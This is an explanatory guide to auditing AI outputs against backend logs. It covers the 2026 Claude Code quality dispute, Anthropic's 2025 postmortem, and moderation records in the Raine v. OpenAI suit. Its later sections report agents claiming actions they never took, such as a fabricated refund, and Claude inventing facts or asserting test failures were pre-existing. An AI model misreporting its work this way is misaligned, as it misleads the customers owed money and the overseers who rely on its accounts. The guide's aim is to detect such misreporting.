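Suppose a customer of the support assistant sends in a screenshot of a reply labeled "Answered by care-3", the safety-tuned model. The operator's log lists general-7, the ordinary model, as the source of that reply. This mismatch has at least seven possible causes, and each would probably leave other evidence.

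| Explanation | Further sign |
|---|---|
| The auditor matched the screenshot to the wrong entry | A second entry from the same account at about the same time |
| The label names the model requested | The same label on other replies for which the log has a timeout |
| The app displayed a stored answer from care-3 | An earlier entry with identical text |
| The customer was in a test group | A group code at the gateway, and the same mismatch for others in the group |
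| One model rewrote the other's answer | Two model calls under one correlation identifier |
| The label was out of date | A different label after the customer reloads the page |
| Someone changed the log | A mismatch with a code that an outside witness holds |

### The procedure

1. Join the sources by correlation identifier or, failing that, by time. A screenshot has no identifier, but the customer's account export may contain a message identifier that the operator can look up.
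2. Establish what each field means, including the label on the screen. Engineers can point to the code that fills it in.
3. Check for retries, caching, experiments and later filtering, using the signs in the table.
4. Replay the request under the same conditions.
5. Find a third record that depends on neither the screen nor the log.
6. Write down which explanations survive, and the reason for dropping each of the others.

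Matching a screenshot to a log entry by time is easy to get wrong. In winter, a phone in Paris shows 22:05 for a message that the server logged at 21:05 UTC, and an app that resends a message after a timeout creates two entries seconds apart. The auditor should convert the time zone, then list everything from that account within several minutes of the converted time. If care-3 answered the first attempt and general-7 the second, the screenshot may show care-3's answer.

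Auditors have as much reason to doubt a screen label as a log field. An Anthropic changelog lists a fixed bug in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, that left the old model's name in the header after the user switched models. An unaltered screenshot taken at that moment would have shown the wrong model name.

Caching, which means storing a finished answer for reuse, is unlikely for a message about someone's despair but quite plausible for "Where is my refund?" The router might log that it chose general-7 even though no model ran and the app displayed an answer that care-3 had written an hour earlier. An entry with no generated text, or a response time of a few milliseconds, would reveal this.

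To run a replay, engineers need the stored prompt version, settings, memories and retrieved pages. They should give the model the recorded results of its tool calls instead of running the tools again, which could issue a second refund. They also need to repeat the replay, because some faults are intermittent and a few clean results can't rule out a rare one. A replay that reproduces the mismatch is therefore much more informative than one that doesn't, but it proves only that the fault can occur.

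The third record has to be independent, so two dashboards that read the same log count as one source. The obvious choice here is the billing record of the company that hosts care-3. It would support the label if it shows a completed call at 21:05, and the log otherwise.

Like any missing entry, a missing sign is evidence only if the system would have kept it. A gateway, for example, may delete group codes after a week.

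### The Claude Code dispute of spring 2026

In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, who directs the AI group at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* on the code-sharing site GitHub. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's own computer, and Laurenzo had analysed 6,852 of them. According to Claw Times, which cites The Register, they contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of thinking, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. According to the blog rentierdigital, the sessions ran from January to early April.

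| Measure | Reported change | Whether the files could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Times Claude read code before an edit | 6.6 to 2 on average | Yes, because each read is a tool call |
| Interventions by a "stop hook", a script that caught Claude quitting early, dodging responsibility or asking permission | None before 8 March, then 10 a day on average to the end of the month | Yes, if the same script was already running before 8 March |
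| Median length of thinking | 2,200 characters in January, 600 in March | Only where the files still held the thinking |

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on the forum Hacker News) replied that a new setting hid Claude's thinking from the screen without reducing it. Transcripts saved under this setting did not contain the thinking, so anyone analyzing them could mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking. Cherny also named two changes that did affect how much Claude thought, and said the team had evaluated both carefully. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had decided for itself how long to think, and on 3 March the default effort level had dropped to medium.

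The point about hidden thinking was sound, but it addressed only one of the three measures. Hiding text from the screen can't make Claude read fewer files before an edit. Laurenzo had estimated that thinking fell by about 67% by late February, so the default change that the reply dated to March cannot have caused that fall. The remaining explanations are the change of 9 February, the hidden text, or both.

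Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three product changes. It dates the effort change a day later than Cherny did.

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Older thinking cleared from resumed sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
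| Instruction to write more briefly | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the effort level because high effort sometimes made Claude think for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. The program notified users of the change and let them reverse it, but most kept the default. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

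Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the session history, so Claude can check at the next turn why it made an edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an idle hour, engineers meant to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. One of the experiments, a change in how the program displayed thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

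The third change was a prompt instruction for Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. But engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

These dates help test Laurenzo's inferences. The brevity instruction came after the files ended, so it can't explain anything in them. The stop hook first intervened on 8 March, four days after the default changed and 18 days before the bug, so the bug can't have started the decline, though it may have made late March worse. The lower default can explain the start only if Laurenzo's team was using it. A team that had already chosen high effort would have kept that level, and the transcripts or Anthropic's servers should show which value each session sent.

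Laurenzo was right that the product got worse at about the time the tool-call figures changed. The inference that February updates caused the decline is unconfirmed, since the earliest change in the postmortem dates from March. The measured fall in thinking length is also uncertain, although a lower effort level would be expected to shorten thinking. The postmortem gives plausible causes for the drop from 6.6 reads to 2, but no figure of its own to compare.

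Later transcripts could have separated the causes better by showing what happened when changes ended. From 7 to 10 April only the bug was active, and from 10 to 16 April none of the three changes was. If the number of reads before an edit had recovered in the second period but not the first, the bug would be the more likely cause. The effect of the brevity instruction is harder to isolate because Opus 4.7 came out on the same day. An auditor could separate the two by looking only at people who stayed on Opus 4.6, who got the instruction without the new model.

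Some users doubted that the postmortem was complete. Fortune (2026) quotes one who appreciated it but did not trust that Anthropic had found every issue. Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive quoted by LeadDev, pointed out that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change. The doubt about completeness has some basis, because the postmortem does not discuss the February change to thinking, which Cherny had said publicly would have affected Laurenzo's figures.

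### When the serving machinery was at fault

Anthropic had been through a similar episode in August and September 2025, when the faults lay in the servers that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to how the company balanced traffic.
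- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. It affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. The software could then discard the likeliest next word. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

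A log of model identifiers would have missed the routing error, because Sonnet 4 did answer. To find it, an auditor would have needed a field recording which group of servers handled each request.

The error also looked larger when counted by users than by requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, though the error initially affected fewer than 1% of requests. Both figures can be true, because if 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, a user who sends 45 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual error rate grew over time, and the errors were not random, since the router tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server. A few people therefore got much worse service than the averages suggested.

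Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores barely changed. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to the traffic change made that day.

The compiler fault shows that a clean replay doesn't rule out a fault. It came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether engineers had debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed it, believing they had solved the underlying problem. A company's list of changes should therefore include removals, which are easy to leave out when nothing new has shipped.

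After that episode, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. In 2026 it could quickly establish that the API and the serving infrastructure were unaffected, but this ruled out only causes in those two places. The three changes of 2026 were in Claude Code itself, which can be faulty even when the API works correctly.

Both episodes involved overlapping changes that reached different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied with when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Taken together, such complaints can look like ordinary grumbling to an engineer. Sorting them by model, product version, date and length of idle time would make a pattern more likely to appear, and an auditor can do this before requesting any logs.

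### Agents that report work they did not do

The text on the screen may also be an agent's account of what it has done. Suppose the support assistant tells a customer, "I've refunded your €40." The auditor should look in the trace for a payment call with the right order and amount, and for a successful result that came back before the sentence appeared.

If a complete trace contains no refund call, the model made the refund up. If the call is there but failed, the next step is to check whether the software passed the error message to the model, because without it the model had no information that the refund had failed. A successful call for the wrong order is a different fault. The customer is owed money in all three cases. When agents delegate tasks, another agent may have made the payment under its own identifier, so the search has to cover every agent in the chain.

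Cherny made this kind of comparison during the Claude Code dispute. A user had sent feedback identifiers for five sessions in which Claude had invented facts that an agent should look up, including a version number for a payment service's API, part of the ID for a saved version of a program, and a list of software packages. In a later comment, again as bcherny, Cherny compared the transcripts with telemetry, the measurements that the software sends back to the company. Every request had asked for high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented something, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

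The telemetry settles which effort level these sessions used. It is weaker evidence that the missing reasoning caused the inventions. The user had picked the sessions because they went wrong, and Cherny did not report how many turns without reasoning were correct. If Claude skips reasoning on most simple turns and usually gets them right, missing reasoning would be a poor warning sign. Cherny suggested a setting that forces a fixed amount of thinking. Two people in the thread tried it without running a controlled test. One reported a huge improvement, and the other soon had similar failures and concluded that it was not the answer.

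When tests fail after Claude has edited a program, it sometimes reports that the failures are "pre-existing", meaning that they were there before it started. Claude Code users disagree about whether to believe this. In the discussion under the first reply by bcherny, one user wrote that it is never true, and another replied that Claude had correctly identified such failures in their projects. An auditor can usually settle the question from the records by restoring the code as it stood before the agent's first edit and running the same tests. If they fail there too, the agent's report was right. The trace should also show whether the agent ran this check itself or only asserted the result.

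These accounts are anecdotes, so they don't give a rate. Measuring one requires a careful choice of denominator. Suppose the support assistant receives 2,000,000 messages a month and replies to 100,000 of them by claiming to have completed an action. The auditor reads a random 400 of those replies and finds 12 with no matching successful call. That is 3% of the claims, with a range of about 1.6% to 5.2%, or about 3,000 false reports a month. An operator could accurately report the same result as 0.15% of all messages, but that figure is much less useful to a customer who has just been promised a refund.

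This sample can't reveal actions the agent took but didn't report to the user, such as a second refund to the same customer. To find those, the auditor also has to search in the other direction, as with missing log entries, by starting from the tool calls and comparing them with what the agent told the user.

### The moderation scores in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Backend records can also contain events that left no sign on the screen. A lawsuit over a teenager's death depends partly on such records.

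Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the company's moderation software scored every message and image he sent, and that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm. They say that 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, and that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

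OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the court, filed on 25 November 2025, the company said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. It also said he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the original complaint quoted selective portions of his chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and according to an update of 17 December, the family chose to keep only part of them sealed. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists further defences, including misuse of the service and Section 230, a US law that protects online services from some lawsuits over content.

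The two sides' main figures are compatible because they measure different things: 377 flags on what the user wrote, and 100 referrals in what ChatGPT answered. A reply can recommend a crisis line and still contain something harmful, and you can't tell that from either count. To judge the replies, someone has to read each flagged message alongside ChatGPT's full answer.

An auditor would also want to know when the software computed the scores. The complaint presents them as OpenAI's own real-time records. If the servers stored them while he was writing, they are directly relevant to what the company could have known. If someone produced them later by running saved messages through a moderation tool, they would show how that version of the tool rates the messages, and the version in use in early 2025 might have rated them differently. The server log, with a time and classifier version for each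 score, would show when the scores were computed and by which version.

The number of flags also depends heavily on the threshold. By the complaint's figures, 196 of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or less. A system that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 occasions to step in, which is still a large number for one child.

The complaint also alleges that a photograph he sent hours before he died, showing how he intended to do it, received a score of 0%. If that figure is right, the check ran on the image and missed the danger. This would support the argument that the safeguards were inadequate, and undercut any suggestion that the software had recognised what this image showed. The family argues more broadly that months of earlier messages should have counted, but scores for single messages can't show whether OpenAI had any process for assessing them together.

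The moderation scores remain allegations, and no court has yet decided what the figures prove. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' suit with eleven others. Other plaintiffs had requested this and OpenAI supported it, but Matthew Raine opposed it. The order, in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused all twelve suits and barred discovery motions until a new judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that on 4 August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side.

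### Wording a finding that nobody can resolve

Some discrepancies remain unresolved after every step of the procedure. Suppose the company that hosts care-3 deletes its call records after 30 days, and the auditor receives the customer's screenshot after 45. The log lists general-7, the label reads care-3, and the auditor has no remaining evidence to determine which is correct.

The word "inconclusive" would be accurate but wouldn't tell the reader much. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem is a better model because its wording changes with the evidence. It says that the compiler fault "has been confirmed" to affect Haiku 3.5, that users' reports about Opus 3 were "compatible with this bug", and that engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but removed the code as a precaution. Readers can tell these levels of certainty apart without knowing about compilers. The 2026 postmortem also signals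 its uncertainty in one place, where it uses "we believe" to introduce its explanation for users reaching their limits too quickly.

An auditor could grade the wording for the screenshot in a similar way:

| State of the evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| An independent record agrees with the log, and engineers reproduced the wrong label | "General-7 wrote this reply. The label was wrong." |
| One explanation fits every record, but nobody reproduced it | "The records are consistent with an outdated label. We could not reproduce the fault." |
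| Two explanations fit, and the deciding record is gone | "We could not determine which model wrote this reply." |

The last of these needs a few more sentences to be of any use. They should give what each record says, which explanations the auditor excluded and how, which remain, and what would have settled the matter. For example:

The customer's screenshot shows the model as care-3, but the operator's log lists it as general-7. The gateway log shows one request, newly generated text and no group code, so we ruled out a retry, a stored answer and a test group. Either the app displayed an outdated label or the log recorded the wrong model. The host's call records would have shown which explanation was correct, but the host had deleted those records before we asked for them. The operator believes that the label was outdated, but we found no record that confirms this.

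The finding should include the operator's view and attribute it to the operator. If an auditor adopts that view without saying so because nobody has disproved it, the company benefits from a doubt it may have created, for instance by choosing a host that deletes records after 30 days. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and treat a mismatch as proof that someone falsified a record. Until there is evidence pointing to a person and a reason, "the log and the label do not match" is a safer description than "the operator misreported the model."

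Auditors should also avoid giving a probability they can't derive. "Probably an outdated label" is fair if engineers have found the same fault in 30 similar cases. Without such cases, it is a guess that readers will remember as a finding.

The finding should then explain how the uncertainty affects the claim under test. One disputed reply among 10,000 flagged messages changes the operator's 99.6% by only a hundredth of a percentage point, though it may matter a great deal to the customer. If 70 customers' exports name general-7 where the log has care-3, the dispute could change the result. If the exports are right, the true figure is 9,890 out of 10,000, or 98.9%, and the operator has missed its 99% target. If the log is right, the operator has met it. The auditor should report both figures and say that the evidence does not establish whether the claim is true. Averaging them would give 99.25%,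 which meets the target but is a figure that neither set of records supports.
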